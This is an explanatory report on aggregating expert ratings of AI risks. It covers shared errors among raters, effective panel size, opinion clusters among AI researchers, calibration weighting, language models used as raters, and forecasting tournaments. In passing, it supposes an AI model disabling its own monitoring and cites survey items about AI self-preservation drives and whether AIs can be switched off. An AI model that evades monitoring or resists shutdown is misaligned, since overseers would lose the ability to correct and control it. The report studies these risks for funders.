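A single number for each risk is enough when the raters broadly agree, or when every plausible way of combining their ratings leads to the same decision. The organiser can check the second condition by ranking the risks with the mean, the median and a rank-based rule. A risk near the top of all three lists needs less explanation than one ranked first on one list and twentieth on another.

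An average can also fall on a value that the experts consider unlikely. When Williams and colleagues averaged their experts' views on how often a new medical test would detect the disease, the resulting distribution had two peaks, near 80% and 100%. Values around 90% had quite a low probability, but a funder who saw only the middle of the range might have taken 90% as the group's view.

Some CHNRI exercises now report more than the average score. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, which used 42 experts, gives a 95% interval for each idea's score and a measure of agreement. The measure equals 1 if all the experts give the same answer and 1/2 if they split equally between two answers. It doesn't distinguish an equal split between "yes" and "no" from one between "yes" and "not sure", although the first is a much sharper conflict. The exercise also looked for clusters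 of experts with similar views, which would help reveal a divide like the one between rich and poorer countries.

The spread of ratings matters most when a grant could do harm. Suppose three raters give one project 10, 10 and 10 units of value, and another 90, 90 and −150. Both average 10. The raters agree that the first project has modest value. The second may be excellent, or the third rater may know of a danger the others have missed, such as a result that would help people build weapons. The funder should find out what that rater knows before paying for the project.

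## When raters share the same assumptions

Every method in the previous section reduces errors that differ from rater to rater. If most of a panel makes the same mistake about a risk, the mean, the median and the rank-based rules will all include that mistake, and the raters' close agreement will make the result look trustworthy. The effect on the ranking depends on how much of each rater's error the others share.

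### The four parts of a rating

A simple model splits a rating into four parts:

*y*<sub>ij</sub> = *t*<sub>i</sub> + *l*<sub>j</sub> + *s*<sub>i</sub> + *e*<sub>ij</sub>

Here *t*<sub>i</sub> is the true value of item *i*, and *l*<sub>j</sub> is rater *j*'s leniency, which is the same for every item. The shared error *s*<sub>i</sub> is the mistake all raters make about item *i*. The individual noise *e*<sub>ij</sub> is the remaining error.

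Averaging reduces only the random error in individual ratings. The error that raters share stays the same size whether 3 people rate an item or 3,000. If everyone rates the whole list, a rater's leniency adds the same amount to every item and doesn't affect the order.

A shared error changes the ranking only if it differs between items. Here is an invented example with a panel large enough for the noise to vanish:

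| Risk | True severity | Average if raters underrate every risk by 0.5 | Average if they underrate only deception by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Pathogen | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Cyberattack | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

If raters underrate every risk, deception still ranks first, but the low ratings could mislead a funder who supports research only on risks rated above a fixed level. If they underrate only deception, it drops to second.

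Measures of agreement can't detect errors that raters share, because they count those errors as signal. Suppose the true values on a list have a variance of 1, the shared errors 0.5 and each rater's independent noise 1, and the shared errors are unrelated to the true values. With 50 raters, the noise in the average has a variance of 1/50 = 0.02, so the averages have a total variance of 1.52. The usual reliability figure is then (1 + 0.5) ÷ 1.52 = 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. But the true values account for only 1 ÷ 1.52, or 66%, of the variance in the averages, and adding raters would hardly raise that share.

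The ratings alone may not show whether a panel knows anything. Suppose the raters on one panel share no errors. The true severity of their items has a variance of 1, and each rater adds independent noise with a variance of 1. A second panel rates items that are all equally severe, but its raters share errors with a variance of 1 and have the same noise. In both panels, any two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Only the first panel's ranking is useful, because the second panel's orders equally severe items by the raters' shared errors.

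### The effective number of raters

The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters whose average would be as precise as the panel's. To calculate it, set leniency aside and suppose that each rater's error has variance σ² and that any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ. The sum of *N* errors then contains *N* variances of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *N*² gives the error variance of the average:

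σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*

The average of *M* independent raters has an error variance of σ²/*M*. Setting the two equal gives:

*M* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

In the four-part model, ρ is the shared error's variance divided by the combined variance of the shared error and the noise. If ρ is 0.3, the raters share 30% of their error variance.

| Raters | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
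| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

At ρ = 0.3, going from ten raters to fifty adds the equivalent of only half an independent rater, and no panel can be equivalent to more than 1/ρ, or 3.3, independent raters. If one rater's typical error is 1 point, the average of ten ratings has a typical error of 0.61 points, and the average of fifty has 0.56. If the raters' errors were independent, these figures would be 0.32 and 0.14.

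*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) traces this formula to a 1985 analysis by Clemen and Winkler. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2004) reaches the same formula, with the same ceiling, for experts who give probabilities. In Kahn's simulations of experts with different levels of correlation, a rule that assumed independence matched the best method when the experts were independent, but its scores fell sharply as the correlation and the number of experts rose. Adding raters can therefore make a forecast worse if the organiser treats each one as independent evidence.

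Published intervals can leave out the error that experts share. The MIT interval for the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects only the differences between the 120 experts. If ρ is just 0.1 and one expert's error variance is 1, the formula shows that noise contributes 0.9/120 = 0.0075 to the variance of the average, while the shared error contributes 0.1. An interval that allowed for both would be nearly four times as wide, running from about 4% to 39%.

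### How strongly experts' errors are correlated

To measure ρ, a researcher needs questions with known answers. Otherwise, two experts' ratings may be correlated simply because both are right.

*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) analysed 40 panels in which 698 experts estimated quantities whose true values researchers knew or later learned. The experts gave a range of values for each quantity, and Cooke recorded where the truth fell within each range. For example, if an expert guessed too low, the truth would be near the top of the range. The average correlation between experts on this measure was 0.39. If errors in ratings had the same correlation ρ, a typical panel of 17 would count as about 2.3 independent raters, and no panel could count as more than 2.6.

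Other analyses agree that correlation is common but disagree about how strong it is. In *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, Wilson (2017) examined all the studies in a database at Delft University of Technology. Correlations between experts were more common than correlations between one expert's answers to different questions. In the studies with correlated experts, methods that accounted for the correlation produced better forecasts.

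Experts in Uncertainty, a European research network, describes an earlier analysis of Delft data that found less dependence between experts than might have been expected. In two test cases, a method that modelled this dependence did worse than one that weighted experts by their past performance. Estimating correlation well from a few questions is harder than allowing for it in principle.

Some published correlations are much higher. Broomell and Budescu cite earlier studies that found 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. They don't specify whether these are correlations between forecasts or between errors. If they are between forecasts, part of the correlation comes from experts correctly telling high values from low ones, so these numbers shouldn't be used directly in the formula.

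The true severity of future AI risks is unknown, so an organiser can't calculate ρ for them directly, but can try several values. If ρ is 0.1, the 120 experts on dangerous capabilities count as 9.3 independent raters, and if it is 0.3, they count as 3.3.

### Where shared errors come from

The most obvious cause is common evidence. Broomell and Budescu model an expert's estimate as a weighted average of several pieces of information, plus noise. In most of the cases they examined, the similarity between experts' estimates depended more on the correlation between the pieces of information than on the correlation between the experts' weights. Two people can disagree about which of five reports matters most and still reach similar answers if the reports all support similar conclusions.

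A test of the model used 16 fantasy-baseball enthusiasts, who judged players' worth from a few statistics. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.61 when the statistics were only loosely related (average correlation 0.27) and 0.88 when the statistics were closely related (0.74). These correlations are between judgements, not between errors, but they show how similar shared information can make people's judgements.

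AI experts read many of the same test results and incident reports, so giving all of them another report on the same tests may not help. In Broomell and Budescu's model, adding a rater usually improves the average more than giving every rater another piece of information. In the same model, extra information can even make the average slightly worse when it closely resembles what the raters already have.

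Researchers who share training and theory can make the same mistake even when they study different evidence. Suppose one group has learned to think of an advanced model as an agent with goals, and another as a tool with faults. If a model disables its own monitoring, the first group may see an early sign of a dangerous goal, while the second may see a badly written instruction. Within each group, people may reach the same conclusion from quite different incidents.

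When a junior researcher doesn't know how tractable a problem is and defers to a senior colleague, the panel counts the colleague's view twice. Open discussion makes deference more likely, and this may have happened when Sempere's participants converged on the value of grants.

Recruiting through the same networks can fill a panel with people who already share a mistaken assumption. Experts asked to recommend colleagues will mostly name people they work with and respect.

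Finally, experts can gain when the risks they study look serious. If only cybersecurity researchers rate cyber risks, and they all exaggerate for this reason, the exaggeration becomes part of the shared error for that item. They may do this without being dishonest, since people tend to choose a field because they think it matters, and their doubts may fade after ten years in it.

### Clusters of opinion among AI experts

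Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for such groups among AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) The survey went to about 1,090 people, mostly authors at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

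| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
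| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field describes two world views. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think catastrophic risks are overstated, AI will have no goals of its own, and people can switch it off. Those who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and want researchers to worry about catastrophes.

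Funders should be wary of treating the experts as two separate camps. Field found the clusters from correlations between beliefs, some as low as 0.25, and the same pattern would appear if experts were spread evenly along a range from one view to the other. The groups also agreed on some points. Even in industry, most respondents thought that technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks, and few people in any group thought that safety work wastes time.

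The results for safety researchers are especially uncertain because only 9% of the sample, or about ten people, were safety researchers. Most of them came from a single Cambridge fellowship programme, where Field ran the survey. Their answers may therefore reflect opinion within that programme rather than among safety researchers in general.

If the gap between groups is even roughly right, a panel's membership can matter more than its size. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, a panel of 80% safety researchers and 20% academics would average 0.8 × 1.57 + 0.2 × 3.27 = 1.91. Reversing the proportions would raise the average to 2.93. The five most severe risks in the MIT study differed by only 0.05 points. That study used a different question and scale, and a gap between groups would change its ranking only if the gap were larger for some risks than for others. But because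 the scores are so close, even a small variation in the gap could change the order.

### How recruitment could have shaped the recent rankings

IAPS mostly invited people who had published papers in each research area. This is a sensible way to find raters who understand the work, but it leaves out most of those who looked at an area, decided it was a dead end and went elsewhere. They would have given it low scores, so their absence would raise every area's rating, probably by different amounts, since some areas are easier to abandon than others.

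The MIT team found some of its experts through colleagues' recommendations and professional networks. If each expert recommended someone who shared their assumptions, the panel would double in size and the intervals around its averages would shrink, but its effective number of raters would hardly change.

Shared assumptions also limit how much the two surveys can confirm each other. If both panels were so large that only shared error remained, with a variance of 1 in each survey and a correlation of 0.8 between the surveys, averaging them would give an error variance of (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. The second survey would then remove only a tenth of the error variance, compared with half if the errors were uncorrelated. Both surveys support testing for dangerous capabilities, and their agreement is stronger evidence if the panels held different assumptions, but neither survey measured those assumptions.

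### Speculative risks and present harms

Some critics think AI safety researchers share an assumption about which harms matter. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has favoured existential, long-term and speculative risks over harms that are more immediate and fall unequally on different groups. They also object to an earlier survey, from an organisation focused on existential risk, that asked researchers for the probability of human extinction, because they think the question leaves no room for people who would describe the danger differently. A ranking can therefore reflect assumptions in the organiser's question as well as those of the raters.

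Their own survey started from a list of people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. The team emailed 99,516 of them at random and analysed 4,260 responses from mid-2024. One question asked what single thing worried people most about AI, and researchers sorted the written answers into categories:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
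| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues take the 3% figure as a corrective to the focus on speculative risks, but it depends partly on how they divided the answers. They counted existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified fears about safety, and human disempowerment as separate categories. Together these come to at most 12%, and probably less because one answer could belong to several categories. Merging categories raises the totals for other worries too. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Existential worries would still be a minority concern, but a larger one than the 3% figure suggests.

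Naming a top worry is also different from estimating severity. Someone may think AI has a 2% chance of killing a million people and still name misinformation, because misinformation is already happening. A funder who multiplies the chance by the harm might give the 2% risk more money. Malicious use, the most common worry, includes the attacks with weapons and software that ranked near the top in the MIT study, so the two surveys don't simply contradict each other.

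The critique is more convincing about who gets to answer. About 5% of researchers who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. For hype, the figures were 2% and 10%. Among women, 8% named bias, compared with 4% of men, and 81% of the respondents were men. Recruiting more of one group would change the order of the worries. Starting from a random list didn't remove this problem, because only 7.6% of those invited responded, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more willing to respond.

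### Shared error or shared knowledge

A group may agree because its members know something that outsiders don't. Doctors agree about vaccines for this reason, and reserving half the seats on a vaccine panel for people who reject vaccines wouldn't improve it. Safety researchers could say that they share a concern about AI for the same reason.

Field's survey offers some support for this reply. 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, or had heard only the name. People who knew more about such ideas were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than humans, 15% thought that people could always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

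Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from rejecting the arguments. But concern could instead lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Some of the links are also weak. For example, familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

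Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages. Three warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, the warnings should have moved people more than the news article did. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance, and the four passages had similar effects. This is only weak evidence against the unfamiliarity explanation, because a few minutes of reading can't replace months of study.

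Better evidence could come from several places:

- **Random access to learning:** If a course on AI safety has too many good applicants, the organisers could choose among them by lottery and compare the views of the winners and losers a year later. This would show whether study changes minds or merely attracts people who already agree, though a course can also teach a mistake.
- **Separate lines of evidence:** Raters who agree for ten different reasons are less likely to share one mistake than raters who all cite the same experiment.
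- **Reaction to bad news for the theory:** If a widely cited result fails when others repeat it, people who relied on it should lower their ratings. A view that never moves probably rests on something other than the evidence its holders cite.
- **Predictions:** Rival groups can forecast the result of the next experiment on which their assumptions disagree, so that events show which assumption was better.

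In Cooke's 40 panels, how much experts agreed did not predict how well the panel performed. Cooke also checked whether experts agreed about where the truth might lie, by counting how often their 90% ranges all contained the true value or all missed it. Experts who agreed more with their colleagues tended to be more accurate in panels that were accurate overall, and less accurate in panels that were not.

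### Recruiting from rival schools

If raters share 30% of their error variance, an organiser gains little by adding more raters with the same assumptions and much more by adding raters with different ones. Broomell and Budescu describe Hogarth's general result that adding an expert who lowers the panel's average correlation can be better than adding the one with the best individual record.

For a ranking of AI risks, rival schools might include machine-learning engineers who doubt that AGI is near, sociologists who study discrimination, and people who defend hospitals or power grids against attacks. They should know enough to judge the items, because someone who has never thought about biological weapons will give ratings that are independent but mostly noise.

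Raters with different job titles can still share the same assumptions. An economist and a biologist may do so, for example, if both moved into AI safety after reading the same book. Before choosing the panel, the organiser could ask candidates a few questions like Field's, such as whether existing methods can produce AGI, and then recruit until each common combination of answers has several raters.

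### Private answers and declared evidence

Collecting ratings before any discussion prevents errors caused by raters deferring to each other during the exercise. Raters can still share errors that come from opinions they absorbed from colleagues years earlier, or from a mistake in a report they have all read.

In the SHELF method for structured discussions, as Williams and colleagues describe it, experts state any vested interests, their expertise and the evidence they are relying on before they make their judgements. An organiser who collects these statements in writing can check whether the raters are all relying on the same source, and whether everyone rating an item would benefit from a high score.

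Asking experts for their reasons can stop an organiser from counting the same evidence twice. In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) model each expert's belief as a sum of pieces of evidence, some of which other experts also have. Suppose a laboratory study adds 2 points to one expert's view of a risk and an incident adds 1, for a total of 3. The same study adds 2 points to a second expert's view, but a reassuring test subtracts 1, for a total of 1. An organiser who sees only the totals and adds them gets 4, which counts the study twice. An organiser who also sees the reasons can count the study once and get 2.

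Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, in their model, a group that shares its reasons learns faster and eventually learns more than one that shares only its beliefs. Their method pays experts according to how much their report improves a supervisor's forecast. Because the payments depend on the outcome, they suit forecasts about next year better than ratings of research that may take decades to matter. Asking experts for their reasons without paying them would still help, though people don't always know what formed their opinions.

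### Asking raters to predict each other

Another way to detect overlapping information is to ask each expert for their own rating and a prediction of the panel's average. Srinivasan and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Palley and Soll that uses the difference between such answers to infer how much information is shared and how much is new.

A simplified example shows why this can work. A public report suggests that a risk deserves a 4, while the raters' private experience suggests a 2 on average. Each rater gives equal weight to the report and their own experience, so the average rating is 3.

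Now each rater predicts the panel's average. Each rater knows the others have read the report but can only guess what they have experienced, and the best guess is the rater's own rating. Each prediction therefore falls halfway between the report's 4 and the rater's own rating, so the predictions average (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5.

The gap between 3.5 and 3 shows that shared information is pulling the ratings up. The organiser can work out the report's value without seeing it, as 2 × 3.5 − 3 = 4, and the average private experience as 2 × 3 − 4 = 2. If there are 50 raters, and each one's experience is independent and as informative as the report, the best estimate counts the report and each rater's experience once. The result is (4 + 50 × 2)/51 = 2.04, well below the simple average of 3.

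The calculation depends on knowing how much weight raters give each source, and on raters thinking carefully about what others know. More seriously, the method can find only the overlap that raters recognise. If everyone's training has led them to misread their private experience in the same way, the error affects both the ratings and the predictions, and the organiser sees no gap to correct. Asking for predictions therefore corrects for shared evidence better than it corrects for a shared theory.

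### Weighting two schools

Once a panel includes rival schools, the organiser must decide how much weight to give each. Suppose 40 raters belong to one school and 10 to another. Raters in the same school share an error with a variance of 1, and the two schools' errors are independent. Each rater's individual noise also has a variance of 1.

The plain mean of all 50 ratings gives the larger school 80% of the weight. The error variance from the schools' shared mistakes is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the noise adds 1/50 = 0.02, for a total of 0.70.

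If each school counts for half, the shared mistakes contribute 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The noise contributes 0.25/40 + 0.25/10 = 0.03, a little more than before because the ten raters now count for more. The total is 0.53, about a quarter less than for the plain mean. No other weights would make it noticeably lower.

The larger school alone would have an error variance of 1 + 1/40 = 1.03. Adding ten more of its own members would reduce this only to 1.02, while adding ten from the rival school would reduce it to 0.70, or to 0.53 if the organiser weighted the two schools equally. Adding a single outsider would reduce it to 0.68 if that person received a third of the total weight, but only to 0.98 in a plain mean of all 41 people.

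Equal weighting does harm when the smaller school is much less accurate. The table keeps everything else the same and increases the variance of that school's shared error:

| Variance of the smaller school's shared error | Plain mean | Equal weight per school | Larger school alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| 1.8 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 1.03 |

When the smaller school's shared error has a variance of 1.8, its typical shared error is about a third greater than the larger school's, and weighting the schools equally no longer beats the plain mean. At a variance of 4, its typical shared error is twice as great as the larger school's, and equal weighting does worse than leaving the smaller school out. The plain mean still benefits from including the smaller school because that school gets only a fifth of the weight.

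The relative size of the schools may be informative. If researchers have been leaving the smaller school because its predictions failed, weighting the schools equally gives those who remain more influence than the evidence supports. But if the larger school grew because funders like its conclusions, its size is little evidence of whether it is right.

Equal weighting also loses its benefit when the schools share a mistake. If the schools' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error variance is 0.86 with the plain mean and 0.78 with equal weights. If the errors are identical, the variance is 1.02 with the plain mean and 1.03 with equal weights, because the extra weight on a small group only adds noise.

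How the organiser defines a school also affects the result. If the organiser splits the larger school into theorists and experimenters and gives the three groups equal weight, that school gets two-thirds of the total. To prevent such choices from deciding the result, the organiser can define the groups before seeing any ratings.

Some methods find the groups from the data. Hartley and French (2021), in *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts*, cluster correlated experts and adjust their judgements using questions with known answers. Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making*, use an algorithm that learns from the results of repeated decisions. It can even use experts who do worse than chance, because reliably wrong advice shows what to avoid. Both approaches need known answers or outcomes. Few exist for AI risks, so the funder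 may do better to look at each school's ranking separately and start with the items that rank high on both.

### Whether AI raters add independence

AI models can provide extra ratings cheaply and without fatigue. An organiser could ask one model to rate every risk 30 times, or ask 15 different models. The extra ratings add little information if their errors are highly correlated.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions and measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high had an error of 1.

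Repeated answers from one model varied independently, but around the wrong value. For the median model, the average error on each question accounted for about 91% of the error variance. By the formula, 30 answers from one model count as 1.1 independent answers. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. It would have reduced the error by 74–79% if the answers had been independent and shared no error on each question.

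Using different models helped only modestly. The errors in single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 different models would count as about 1.65 independent raters. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families, so using several developers' models may add little. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five similarly accurate models, the error was 6.6% lower than for teams that each used one model, but no mixture was better than the best single-model team.

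Debate made the models agree without making them much more accurate. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the variance of their shared error fell by only 0.9%. An organiser watching the answers converge might have thought the models were correcting each other.

Only about 17% of the shared error came from a tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main source. The rest could come from learning the same facts from similar text, or from the questions themselves.

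These results don't transfer directly to ratings of AI risk. The models were small and free for anyone to download, and the questions covered an enormous range of sizes. More capable models may make smaller errors, but Fortuna and Bertalanič cite earlier studies in which such models had more closely correlated errors, so their errors won't necessarily be more independent.

Even if a model's errors were uncorrelated with the experts', counting each of its answers as a separate rating could make a panel less accurate. Let one rater's error variance be 1, and suppose a single answer from the model is as accurate as one expert's rating. The average of ten experts whose errors correlate at ρ = 0.3 has an error variance of 0.37. The average of thirty model answers whose errors correlate at ρ = 0.906 has an error variance of 0.91. A plain average of all 40 gives the model three-quarters of the weight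 and has an error variance of 0.53, higher than that of the experts alone. Counting the model as one rater among 11 reduces it to 0.31.

The real gain would probably be smaller, because models learn from text that AI experts write and read. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's scores closely matched those of human experts, but this could come from shared knowledge or from shared mistakes. To find out how much a model adds, an organiser would have to compare its errors with the experts' on questions whose answers are known.

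## Checking raters against known answers

The MIT experts' severity estimates cover the period to late 2030, so nobody can score them yet. But an organiser can test the same experts on calibration questions, with answers it can check sooner. If the truth often falls outside the ranges they were 90% sure of, a funder has reason to doubt their confidence about severity too.

### How Cooke's method works

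The best-known way to do this is the classical method, which Roger Cooke set out in 1991. Experts give a low, a middle and a high value for each quantity. They should think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the low value, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 95% chance of falling below the high one. They do this for both the calibration questions and the questions the organiser cares about.

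The three values create four bins, and the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for comparing these shares with what happened:

*T* = 2*N* Σ *s*<sub>k</sub> ln(*s*<sub>k</sub> / *p*<sub>k</sub>)

*N* is the number of calibration questions, *s*<sub>k</sub> is the share of true answers that fell in bin *k*, and *p*<sub>k</sub> is the share expected to fall there if the expert is perfectly calibrated. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance.

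Each expert also gets a second score, for information, which is higher when their ranges are narrower. The organiser multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. The organiser then applies these weights to the experts' answers to the real questions.

In an invented example, three experts answer ten calibration questions. The true answers all lie between 0 and 100 and fall evenly above and below 50. All three experts give 50 as their best guess every time, but they differ in how sure they are.

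| Expert | 90% range | True answers outside it | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 to 70 | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 79% |
| B | 40 to 60 | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 20% |
| C | 45 to 55 | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 1.76 | under 1% |

A well-calibrated expert should miss about one answer in ten. Two misses could easily be bad luck, but six could not. C's narrow ranges give it an information score three times A's, but they can't make up for its frequent misses, which leave its calibration score more than 400 times lower.

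### Performance weights against equal weights

In 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens compared, performance weights scored higher than equal weights 44 times. This early evidence for the method is weaker than it looks because, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, the comparison used the same questions that had set the weights. It also measured performance as calibration multiplied by information, the quantity the method is designed to maximise.

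A fairer test uses some questions to set the weights and others to score the results. In 2014, Eggstaff and colleagues did this for 62 studies, and the magazine Resources reports that performance weights still helped. That addresses the first objection but not the second, because the test still used the method's own score. Other researchers found less benefit. According to Williams and colleagues, Clemen found in 2008 that performance weights gave narrower ranges than equal weights but worse calibration, and Lin and Cheng found in 2009 that the two performed about equally well.

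Asking experts for ranges may matter more than weighting them by performance. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared ways of predicting 580 quantities from the answers of 530 experts. The baseline combined the experts' middle values with equal weights. Combining their whole distributions instead, still with equal weights, improved the predictions by 46%, and weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 65%. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, suggests a possible reason. Single-number forecasts are occasionally wrong by enormous amounts, which averaging may not correct.

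Performance weights help only if some experts really are better than others. In a 2019 draft covering 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues tested whether luck could explain the differences between experts. They calculated that if luck were ruled out in all 49 studies, about 10 of those conclusions would probably be wrong.

It also takes many questions to tell a good expert from a lucky one. Clemen thought the method probably needs more than ten. Bolger and Rowe, who criticised performance weighting in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, and few AI experts would answer that many questions.

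Calibration questions are also less informative when their answers share a cause. If AI improves faster than anyone expected, the answers to ten questions about test scores could all land near the top of everyone's ranges. An expert would then seem to have made ten mistakes instead of one. In Calleo's simulations, shared causes led up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts to fail a test that should have failed 5% of them. In three real studies from the social sciences, 18 to 21 questions gave only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

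*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that equal weights for a panel of AI models were competitive when all the models were strong, but fragile once unreliable models joined. With a human panel, a funder could reasonably use a short set of calibration questions to find the few people whose ranges are badly wrong, and weight everyone else equally.

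### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The largest check on people who estimate AI risk comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with proven records in forecasting contests) answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what actually happened in AI:

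| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts underestimated it less on all four questions. If the questions were independent and each group were treated as one forecaster, these results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. However, all four answers depended on how quickly AI models improved. If the four questions amount to a single question, the odds are only between 2 and 4 to 1.

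Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts also expected more progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were further off. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50.

Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. An organiser should therefore score a trend line alongside the experts' forecasts and see how many experts do better.

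The most important result for a funder is that accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with how worried forecasters were about long-run catastrophe, so a funder can't settle an argument about AI risk by asking who predicted test scores best. Most of the 38 questions weren't about AI, though, and the next large group will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

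In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, which it surveys roughly every month. As the answers to more questions become known, it should become possible to score the same people on many forecasts. The institute also runs ForecastBench, which, according to Longterm Wiki, compares AI models' forecasts with those of the public and superforecasters. An organiser could use its results to choose which models to add to a panel.

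### When people with opposed views worked together

If neither side has a clearly better record, they might still agree on what evidence would change their minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, while the worried participants were experts recommended by funders' staff and others in effective altruism. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

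Participants' estimates changed very little. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants didn't attribute their changes to the project's arguments.

The researchers doubt that misunderstanding was the main cause of the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was less sure, because the sceptics' account of the worried group's position left out that group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right.

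The two groups agreed about more than their headline numbers suggest:

| Question | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

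Severe harm here includes large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived.

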